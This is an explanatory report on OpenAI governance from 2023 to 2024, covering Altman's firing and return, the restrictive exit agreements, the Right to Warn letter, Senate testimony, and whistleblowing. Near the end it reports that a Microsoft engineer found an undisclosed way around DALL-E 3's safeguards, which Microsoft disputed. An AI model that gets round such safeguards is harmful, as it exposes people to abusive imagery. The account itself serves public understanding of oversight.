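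OpenAI could answer suspicions about profit by pointing to its unusual structure. It had begun as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The directors had a duty to humanity, not to investors. In November the board fired Altman, who had told Bloomberg in June that nobody should trust a single person with this technology and that it was important that the board could fire him.

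### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chair. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Altman and Brockman held the other two seats. The four said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but they gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that night.

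Investors and executives spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. CBS News later reported that while he was out of office, he texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Hours later Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there.

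The staff letter began circulating on Monday. Signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and threatened to follow Altman unless the board resigned and reinstated him. They could make that threat because Microsoft had assured them of jobs for every OpenAI employee, SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* reported. They complained that the board had replaced Murati against the company's interests after the company's managers had worked "around the clock" for a settlement, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They also alleged that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, as the Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

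That last remark was defensible for directors whose duty was to humanity, because closing a company that becomes dangerous might serve the mission. But employees took it to mean that the people in charge of their jobs did not mind losing the company.

More than 500 people had signed by the time the first reports appeared. By the end of Monday the count was 747 of 770, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every name belonged to an employee. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier, also signed and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the decision, PYMNTS reported. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

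### Why almost everyone signed

Loyalty explains some of the signatures. Altman had raised the money, Brockman had helped write the code, and the people who resigned on Friday night did so before anyone had promised them work. But only four people resigned that night, and nearly everyone else stayed until Microsoft had offered them jobs.

Staff also had a great deal of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. If the company had collapsed, the sale would have too. Microsoft promised to match employees' pay, but it had no obligation to buy their OpenAI equity at that price. Employees therefore had strong financial reasons both to threaten to leave and to hope they would never have to. Some told Business Insider in December that they had felt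 pressured to sign and had not wanted to work for Microsoft.

The speed with which employees signed the letter suggests that fear of OpenAI's collapse was also a major reason for signing. Signing became easier as the list grew. An employee who disliked the letter could ignore it when it had 50 names, but at 500 she had to consider what would remain of OpenAI if her colleagues left, and whether she wanted them to remember that she had refused. The researcher Noam Brown wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", which is more a prediction about the company than a tribute to them. Toner said in a 2024 interview that staff had been told the only choices were Altman's immediate return or the end of the company, and that many were afraid to oppose Altman.

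The board gave staff no reason to resist Altman's return. The directors had accused him of a lack of candour but would not say what he had hidden. A senior executive told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance, finances or safety, and Shear wrote that no specific disagreement about safety lay behind it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified years later that nobody had given him a clear explanation. Even an employee who cared deeply about safety would have had to risk her job and savings to support directors who would not explain their decision.

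Nobody surveyed the signatories, so weighing their motives is partly guesswork. Fear that OpenAI would collapse best explains the near-unanimity, because it could move even people who felt little loyalty and owned little equity. The 97% signing rate is weak evidence that staff had judged Altman honest, because they had not seen the case against him.

### What the directors had seen

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board had the authority to act as it did, and it acted after a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that the directors had moved hastily, without a full inquiry, and that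 Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that deception and "resistance to thorough oversight" should be unacceptable. Toner repeated her concerns to the Senate that September.

Much more emerged in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland in April. He had sued in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. Newsday reported that there had been "no single cause" but a pattern of behaviour, which Robertson and Lopatto (2026) said concerned honesty and candour. Toner said she had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and had not been surprised, because the board was used to being poorly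 informed.

Sutskever said he had been considering his concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

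These witnesses were under oath, and Sutskever had a financial reason to favour OpenAI. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that he estimated his stake in the company at about $7 billion. But their accounts are less independent than they seem. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the outside directors, that most of its screenshots came from Murati, and that he had since realised that some of what he thought he knew was second-hand. So part of what Toner acted on had passed from Murati to Sutskever to her. Murati and Sutskever then both signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Musk's lawyers, who had reason to make Altman look dishonest, also chose which testimony to stress.

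Altman told the jury that there had been misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News, and criticised how the directors had removed him.

WilmerHale's summary and the former directors' testimony can both be right. The board dismissed Altman because directors no longer believed what he told them, not because a particular model was dangerous. But a board that learns of a major release from Twitter can't judge whether the next one is safe. There is little evidence here for the popular story that cautious directors tried to stop a reckless launch, and much more that they doubted they could supervise him at all.

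### A board that staff could overrule

OpenAI's directors had complete formal authority over the company and could dismiss its chief executive without consulting investors or staff. WilmerHale agreed that they had acted lawfully. But the company's value lay mostly in its staff of about 770 people, and Microsoft was ready to hire them all. If they left, the board would control an office, some software and contracts it could no longer fulfil.

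The Project Maven protesters had made Google give up a small contract. OpenAI's staff won a much larger concession, the return of their chief executive, in two days and with almost no resignations, because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once for the same employer. Gebru had made such a threat alone and lost her job.

Google's protesters had used their value as employees to restrain executives, whereas OpenAI's staff used theirs to defeat the board, which alone had the formal power to restrain their chief executive. Some of them surely believed that this was better for safety, since the alternative was to move the same research to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have supervised it. The staff also had a financial motive, because an employee waiting to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation loses money whenever a board slows or stops the company, even for good reasons.

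The directors told staff about their decision only afterwards. Toner has said they kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to block them if he found out. They may have been right, but because of the secrecy, by the time they needed employees' support, Altman's allies had been talking to those employees all weekend and the board had shown them no evidence. Two years later OpenAI finished restructuring its for-profit business, over the objections of former employees who had filed a brief in Musk's case.

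## Spring 2024: The exit agreements that silenced former OpenAI staff

On 14 May 2024, the two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety team resigned. Former colleagues who might have explained why said almost nothing. Three days later, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported a reason for their silence: OpenAI had been telling departing staff that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company.

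### The safety team loses its leaders

Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had been mostly absent since the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. He left politely, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build "both safe and beneficial" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than humans. His co-leader, Jan Leike, at first posted only "I resigned" (Piper, 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*).

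On 17 May Leike explained his resignation on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic soon afterwards.

The two men had led Superalignment, a team that OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years, but Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received it. After the two men left, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining researchers to other groups.

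The promise set no yearly amount, so OpenAI could have met it by providing most of the computing power in the fourth year. But the company disbanded the team after ten months. That summer Senator Schatz's office (2024) published a letter asking whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. On 1 August Altman wrote on X that the company would give at least 20% to safety efforts "across the entire company". Those efforts could include work OpenAI needed for its products anyway, such as stopping ChatGPT from giving dangerous answers. Outsiders also had no way to check the figure.

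Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had already left OpenAI, estimated that by August nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had also left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which entitled them to a share of future profits. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the rules for those units, but it was long and few employees had much reason to study it. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign a "general release". If they didn't, the company would cancel all their units, including vested ones, and could reclaim money it had already paid out on them.

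A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, such as an employer's failure to pay a bonus. But OpenAI's agreement called for a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and OpenAI used that wording to add much more.

A departing employee first received a letter reminding her of the 60-day rule, then the release itself. The version that OpenAI (2024) was using that year required her to give up legal claims, including claims for discrimination, retaliation and whistleblowing. It also forbade her, with no end date, from disparaging OpenAI, its managers or its investors to anyone in a way "reasonably calculated to harm" the company's reputation. The clause listed disparaging statements separately from defamatory ones, so an accurate criticism could breach it.

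In return, she could keep her vested units. She had already earned those, so OpenAI was offering her nothing new.

Another clause required her to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but if one of them talked, she was liable. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement would breach it. The wording covers only the terms, not the agreement's existence, but a former employee who explained that she couldn't criticise OpenAI would still be revealing a term. Outsiders could easily take her silence to mean she had no complaints.

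She also had to decide quickly. The release became void if she didn't sign within seven days, although the rules for the units allowed 60. Vox reported that when one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Any dispute with OpenAI over the agreement would have to go to a private arbitrator, and the loser would pay the winner's legal fees.

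The two documents gave OpenAI several ways to reduce or freeze what a former employee owned.

| Power | When OpenAI could use it | Effect on vested units |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | No signed release within 60 days | Units fall to zero |
| Recovery | A breach of the signed release | OpenAI takes the units back and can claim damages and legal fees |
| Removal | The company decides in good faith that someone's membership would seriously harm its interests | Units can fall to zero |
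| Buyback | Any time after departure | The company buys the units at "Fair Market Value" |
| Tender offers | Each sale | The company chooses who can sell, how many units and at what price |

Vox described the removal power as covering anyone the company dismissed. The text required more than dismissal, but it was also vaguer than that description, so a company could have tried to use it against a persistent critic who had signed everything.

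Control over tender offers was probably the most useful of these powers. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his units. Instead, it sent new papers warning him that anyone who didn't sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would still own the units but might not be able to sell them for years. Altman could therefore say truthfully that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

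A court might well have refused to enforce these terms. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI had arguably given nothing. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual". But the threat could work without a court, because an employee with a week to decide would have had to risk millions of dollars to challenge it.

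### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He quit in April 2024 after, in his words, "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", and did not sign the release. *Time* put the equity he was risking at about $2 million, while *The New York Times* reported about $1.7 million. He estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

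Even after his refusal, he could not publish internal test results, because he had promised to protect OpenAI's confidential information when he joined. He wrote at the time that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say and was a little scared of media attention. He was giving up most of his family's wealth mainly to keep the option of criticising OpenAI later.

Kokotajlo could immediately talk about the exit terms because he had never agreed to keep them secret. He confirmed publicly that he had expected to lose his equity. Without him, Piper would have had to rely on leaked documents and on people who risked a great deal by speaking to her. He later became known for his forecasts of AI progress and signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public.

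He kept his units. OpenAI backed down before his 60 days ran out, so nobody knows whether it would have cancelled the units.

### OpenAI backs down

Piper's first report appeared on Friday 17 May. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her this was a change in policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

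On Saturday Altman apologised, writing, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity and promised that OpenAI would never use it. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that Altman also said the company had never enforced the provision.

The dispute continued after his apology. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside OpenAI, where many employees had assumed that vested equity was as safe as salary already paid. On 22 May Piper published the documents, including the signatures on them. OpenAI then promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release most former staff from the ones they had signed. The next day, completing a six-day reversal, it wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled,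 and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

### What executives knew

Altman's signature appears three times on the last page of the April 2023 agreement, which contained the 60-day rule and the control over tender offers. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, was the named signatory of the release. Jason Kwon, then general counsel, signed the letter telling staff that they must sign within 60 days "in order to retain" their units.

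Kwon told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted. But OpenAI representatives were still warning people about their equity that spring.

Altman's signatures prove that he approved the agreement, but not that he had read the 60-day rule, which comes about fifty pages in. Chief executives sign many long documents that their lawyers have prepared. Someone senior probably did know, because Kwon's letter was short and stated the condition plainly. In a 2025 court declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov wrote that Altman "had directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge" of the practices, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had first-hand experience, but he worked for Anthropic by then and so also had a competitor's interest. On the public evidence, OpenAI's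 leadership was responsible for the terms, but whether Altman understood them before 2024 remains disputed.

### What former staff could say afterwards

OpenAI's messages varied in wording but left confidentiality agreements in force. In some, the company wrote that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. OpenAI released one person who had worked there in 2017 from only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. The secrecy clause still applied, so he could not announce his release without mentioning an agreement he had to keep secret. He asked for permission and got it.

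The release stated that only a document signed by both sides could change it, which left some doubt about whether OpenAI's email was legally binding. In practice, OpenAI would have struggled to justify suing someone after telling them in writing that it wouldn't. The company also made an exception for mutual agreements, in which it had promised not to disparage the employee either. Piper said this exception covered Sutskever and probably some of Anthropic's leaders, who had come from OpenAI. A non-disparagement clause could not stop Sutskever from answering questions under oath, as he later did in Musk's lawsuit.

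*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a list of former staff and their current workplaces compiled by volunteers, suggested that many people were still bound by the old terms. It estimated that over 500 people might have signed, and only five had publicly reported a release. Several people on the list held senior posts in government AI safety institutes or organisations that test models, where a secret promise not to criticise OpenAI would be a serious conflict of interest. Piper replied that she had heard from many people whom OpenAI had released and from nobody it had left out, except those with mutual agreements. Her evidence is better than the count of public announcements, because most people have little reason to publicise an old contract.

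It is also unclear how much the clause had silenced people. Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI and led research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had signed it. In a comment on the list, she said that the risk to her money had never affected what she said and that she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. In her experience, three other things did more to discourage criticism: confidentiality agreements, labs' informal power over critics' colleagues and collaborators, and researchers' wish to appear neutral. Barnes is only one person and had sold her equity the year before, but her account suggests that the clause was not the only reason people stayed silent.

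People who still owned units continued to worry about tender offers. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked. In June 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI had promised current and former staff equal access to future sales. But in July 2026 a former researcher named Ho, who had just founded a company, told Fortune (2026) that he was still "stressing" about his vested OpenAI equity, which made up a huge part of his net worth.

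### The complaint to the SEC

Anonymous whistleblowers took the contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission that summer. They relied on the agency's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, which forbids anyone to hinder a person from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to hinder such contact, or threatening to enforce one, breaks the rule. The SEC does not have to show that anyone stayed quiet.

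In a letter of 1 July to SEC chair Gary Gensler, also sent to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, the whistleblowers asked the agency to investigate OpenAI, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024). Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* reports their allegations that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had barred them from accepting government payments for whistleblowing. The SEC pays successful whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

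The 2024 release fits the allegation about payments better than the one about consent. It expressly allowed people to give information to any state or federal agency, but required them to give up money from claims that an agency pursued on their behalf, which a lawyer could read as covering an SEC award. A year earlier, the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for similar separation agreements, which let staff report to the agency but made them waive awards. The allegation about consent may have concerned older contracts. Law360 noted that the whistleblowers sometimes called them "prior NDAs" and that it was not clear whether they were still in effect.

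Rule 21F-17 protects only reports about violations of securities law, such as misleading investors, so even a complete victory would have done little for someone whose only concern was safety. The whistleblowers used this rule because no equivalent existed for AI.

Grassley, a Republican with a long record of supporting whistleblowers, followed up on 1 August with a letter to Altman. Grassley (2024) wrote that the agreements might be "stifling your employees" from making protected disclosures to regulators. He asked what OpenAI had changed and requested documents to prove it, according to the Press Herald (2024). He later introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and his office cited AI companies' alleged use of restrictive agreements as a reason for it. The link between the exit agreements and the bill is therefore documented, which is not true of most interventions. Any SEC action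 is harder to trace because the agency normally investigates in private.

### Anthropic changes its terms

At the end of June 2024, a post on an online forum alleged that Anthropic had also asked people to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied within days. He acknowledged that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and said that this conflicted with its mission.

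Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June, about a week after OpenAI's reversal. McCandlish said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, that the company would not enforce the terms against people raising safety concerns, and that it had never tied the clause to vested equity. That last difference is large, because OpenAI's staff stood to lose equity they already had, whereas someone who refuses severance pay gives up a new benefit. The timing suggests that OpenAI's scandal prompted Anthropic's review, though McCandlish did not say so.

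### Why the concession came so fast

Unlike the directors who had fired Altman, Piper published her evidence, so anyone could compare his apology with his signatures. OpenAI therefore could not dismiss the story as the grievance of a few former employees.

The demand was also easy to meet. Critics wanted OpenAI to delete terms that it said it had never used, and doing so would not delay a product or require a new law. Keeping the terms would have hurt the company more, because it was competing for researchers who expected to own what they had earned.

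Current employees had the strongest reason to care, because they would face the same exit agreements when they left, even if they thought the safety researchers were wrong about everything else. Six months earlier, almost all of them had threatened to quit to bring Altman back as chief executive. He owed his job to their loyalty, so he could hardly tell them that keeping their vested equity depended on not criticizing the company after they left.

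If Kwon was right that his team had found the problem in April, OpenAI might eventually have changed the exit papers without publicity. But that would not explain why it wrote to hundreds of former employees only after Piper published the documents. Leike's complaint about computing power became public on the same day as Piper's first report, but OpenAI made no comparable concession to him. Doing so would have taken scarce chips away from its products, and Leike had published no documents showing how much computing power his team had received.

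## Summer 2024: The Right to Warn letter and insiders' testimony to the Senate

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI assured its former staff that their vested equity was safe, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs asked for a broader protection, that every lab let its staff warn outsiders about danger without punishing them for it. In July senators sent OpenAI written questions about safety, and in September they heard testimony from four people who had worked for or helped to govern OpenAI, Google and Meta.

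### The case for a right to warn

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share some of their non-public information about risks with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, they argued, but confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the company itself. They added that ordinary whistleblower law did not protect employees enough, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

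The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, a lab would neither make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks nor punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". OpenAI had just promised to drop its non-disparagement clauses, but this principle would also stop a lab from excluding critics from tender offers.

Second, labs would provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation. Staff would need to be able to check that nobody could identify them, which an ordinary company hotline doesn't allow. Third, labs would support open criticism and let staff raise risks in public, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.

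The last and most contentious principle was that a lab would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about a risk after other ways of raising it had failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to be free to go straight to the public.

Suppose a researcher has test results suggesting that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The promises about criticism would let her tell a newspaper that she thought the model was dangerous, but she would need the promise about confidential information to safely hand over the results.

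Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had left the company and signed by name. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked there. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there, was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. A year earlier, more than 350 people had signed the statement on extinction, which contained no demands on their employers.

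### OpenAI's reply and the objections

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* noted that OpenAI had announced the committee only a week earlier and had included many of its own directors. The signatories had already written that they did not think special corporate structures were enough, so the committee was unlikely to satisfy them.

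Critics complained that the letter described no specific wrongdoing. Nanda said he had signed it even though he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. Kokotajlo did give *The New York Times* an example, a Microsoft test in India that had gone ahead without a safety board's approval. People bound by confidentiality agreements can't easily publish their evidence, and the letter was asking for permission to do so. But without examples, readers could not tell whether the labs were hiding serious dangers or whether staff had lost ordinary arguments.

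Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the letter on different grounds. He thought some confidential information from labs would be dangerous to release, and that the letter left each employee to decide what to disclose. He also expected product teams to stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they feared leaks. Safety researchers would then be less effective, because they can do most when they hear about a plan early.

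The letter's weakest point was that it did not say who would judge whether a reporting process was adequate or had failed, so a company and an employee could both claim to be following the principles. A law protecting reports to a regulator with technical staff would avoid much of this problem, since the regulator could examine dangerous details without publishing them. The signatories instead asked companies for promises, although they also wrote that they did not trust every company to share information voluntarily.

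No frontier lab publicly adopted everything on the letter's list. Anthropic came closest to meeting its request on criticism, adding a promise to its safety policy in October 2024 not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns the same month, but its anonymous reporting line was not independent of the company. Neither lab agreed to tolerate leaks of confidential information to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun dropping non-disparagement clauses before the letter came out on 4 June, so the letter did not cause those first changes.

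### Senators write to OpenAI

On 12 July, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had fit the safety tests for GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. On 22 July, Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues sent Altman a list of questions.

The senators asked about the promised computing power, the exit agreements, how employees could raise concerns, and whether OpenAI would let government agencies test its next major model before release. Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, replied within ten days that the company was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols". Altman gave more specific answers on X on 1 August. He repeated that OpenAI had cancelled its non-disparagement terms and said it was working on a deal to give the US AI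 Safety Institute, a new government testing body, early access to its next model.

The institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August. They were the most useful development to follow the senators' letter, but the letter probably didn't cause them. Altman described the talks as already under way, and Anthropic signed although the senators had not written to it. The agreements were voluntary. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, told senators in September that the agreements' value would depend on what testers could access and when, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024).

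### What four insiders told the Senate

Toner was speaking at a 17 September hearing of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. It was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that people from the technology industry had dominated the series. Hawley observed that the executives among them always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they said. The new witnesses had less reason to praise the labs, though not all were disinterested. Margaret Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and David Evan Harris advised a group promoting technology laws in California.

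Saunders made the most serious allegation from direct knowledge. He spent three years at OpenAI, part of it on the Superalignment team, and resigned in February 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he stated that for long periods OpenAI's systems had weaknesses that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He gave no dates or technical details. He also told senators that OpenAI was reluctant to adopt security measures that slowed its researchers, and that it often promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety work to do.

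His claims about OpenAI's newest model, o1, were weaker because the company released it after he had left. He said it had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal. But in OpenAI's published results, a version of o1 did about as well as the average contestant under contest rules, and it reached a gold-medal score only when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50. An OpenAI system did reach a gold-medal score under contest rules a year later.

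Toner gave two examples of what she called "fragile" internal guardrails. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to approve new releases, but Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the joint board's approval. Kokotajlo had described this incident in June, and it happened while Toner was a director of OpenAI. Her second example was the GPT-4o launch, which took place after she had left OpenAI's board, so she was passing on other people's concerns.

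Hawley then read Altman's 2023 assurance that OpenAI tested its models extensively before release, and asked Toner whether it was accurate. She replied that the company's activities could accurately be described that way, but that the question was "how much is enough". Her answer makes the rest of her testimony more credible, because a witness out for revenge would probably have given a simpler one.

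Mitchell and Harris described how career incentives at large companies discourage safety work. Mitchell (2024), in *Oversight of AI*, recalled that Google rewarded staff for launching things, so she and her colleagues had turned one of their safety practices into something they could launch. This was the "model card", which describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Preventing harm earned less credit, she said, because "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist".

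Harris had worked on the civic integrity and responsible AI teams at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023. He told senators that neither team still existed. An acquaintance had once told Harris that he never joined such teams because he would have nothing to show at his performance review. Mitchell, at a different company, had separately reached much the same conclusion and put it in writing before the hearing.

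Harris also described a joke that he said was told at two of the largest technology companies. In the joke, regulators are a bear that chases the companies and eats the slowest, so a company needs only to be slightly more responsible than the worst one.

The witnesses disagreed about the future of AI. Saunders thought AGI was plausible within three years, and saw at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" in about that time. Toner gave no forecast of her own, but reported that many people in the labs expected human-level AI within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She argued that policymakers should prepare for both. Mitchell said she didn't know what human-level intelligence would mean for a machine, and preferred systems built for particular tasks. Harris thought the date mattered little, because people worried about extinction and people worried about election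 fraud wanted much the same laws. He expected fake voices that could talk live to millions of people at once.

### What became of their requests

All four witnesses supported parts of the framework for AI legislation that Blumenthal and Hawley had published a year earlier. Blumenthal said the text of a bill would be ready "very, very shortly".

| Request | Witnesses | What followed |
|---|---|---|
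| Protect staff who report risks that break no law | Saunders, Toner, Mitchell | A federal bill and a California law in 2025 |
| Require outside testing or audits | Saunders, Toner, Mitchell | Voluntary agreements with the AI Safety Institute, then a federal bill in 2025 |
| Write reporting duties for advanced AI into law | Toner | The federal proposal lapsed in 2025, and California passed its own law |
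| License AI developers | Harris | No federal law |
| Clarify who pays for harm | Toner, Harris | A federal bill in 2025 |
| Mark AI-made content so that people can identify it | Mitchell, Harris | A California law, signed two days after the hearing |

The proposal on reporting shows why Toner wanted a statute. In September 2024 the Commerce Department was planning to use President Biden's executive order to make developers report regularly on their most powerful models. Only Congress could have repealed a statute, but President Trump revoked the order on his own four months after the hearing, and the department never finished the rule.

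The hearing did not influence California's new laws on AI-made media, because the legislature had already passed them. On the day Harris testified, Governor Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes that Harris had helped write. A federal court later struck down both. Harris told senators that industry lobbyists in California often got "shall" changed to "may" at the last minute, which made requirements optional.

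In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill requiring developers to put advanced models through a federal testing programme, and Hawley joined Senator Dick Durbin in proposing a liability law. Both subjects had come up at the hearing, but they were already in the 2023 framework, so the witnesses can't have originated them.

The witnesses probably had more influence on whistleblower protection. Saunders asked for a government contact point and for protection that covered risks to society as well as suspected crimes. Mitchell wanted an agency that a worried employee could call with a hypothetical question. She called existing protections "virtually meaningless" because a company can fire someone at will and deny that it is retaliating. Toner said an employee had to guess whether her concern was financial enough for the SEC to protect her. Blumenthal called this gap in the law "a very important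 point". The following year Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar, who had all attended, co-sponsored Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill, as did Schatz. Grassley had been pursuing the issue since the exit agreements became public, so the hearing more likely helped the bill gain supporters than prompted it.

### Shane Jones and the image generator

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had tried a narrower approach that spring. In his spare time, he tested Copilot Designer, a Microsoft image generator that used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model, though he did not work on the product. In December 2023 he told Microsoft that he had found a way around DALL-E 3's safeguards, and Microsoft sent him to OpenAI. When he got no answer, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete the letter, and he reluctantly did so, according to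 *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024).

At the end of January, days after fake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread online, Jones wrote to Washington state's attorney general and members of Congress. GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt* reported that he called the images an example of the abuse he had feared. Microsoft responded that his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image tools, according to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*. Outsiders could not easily settle the dispute because Jones had not published his method.

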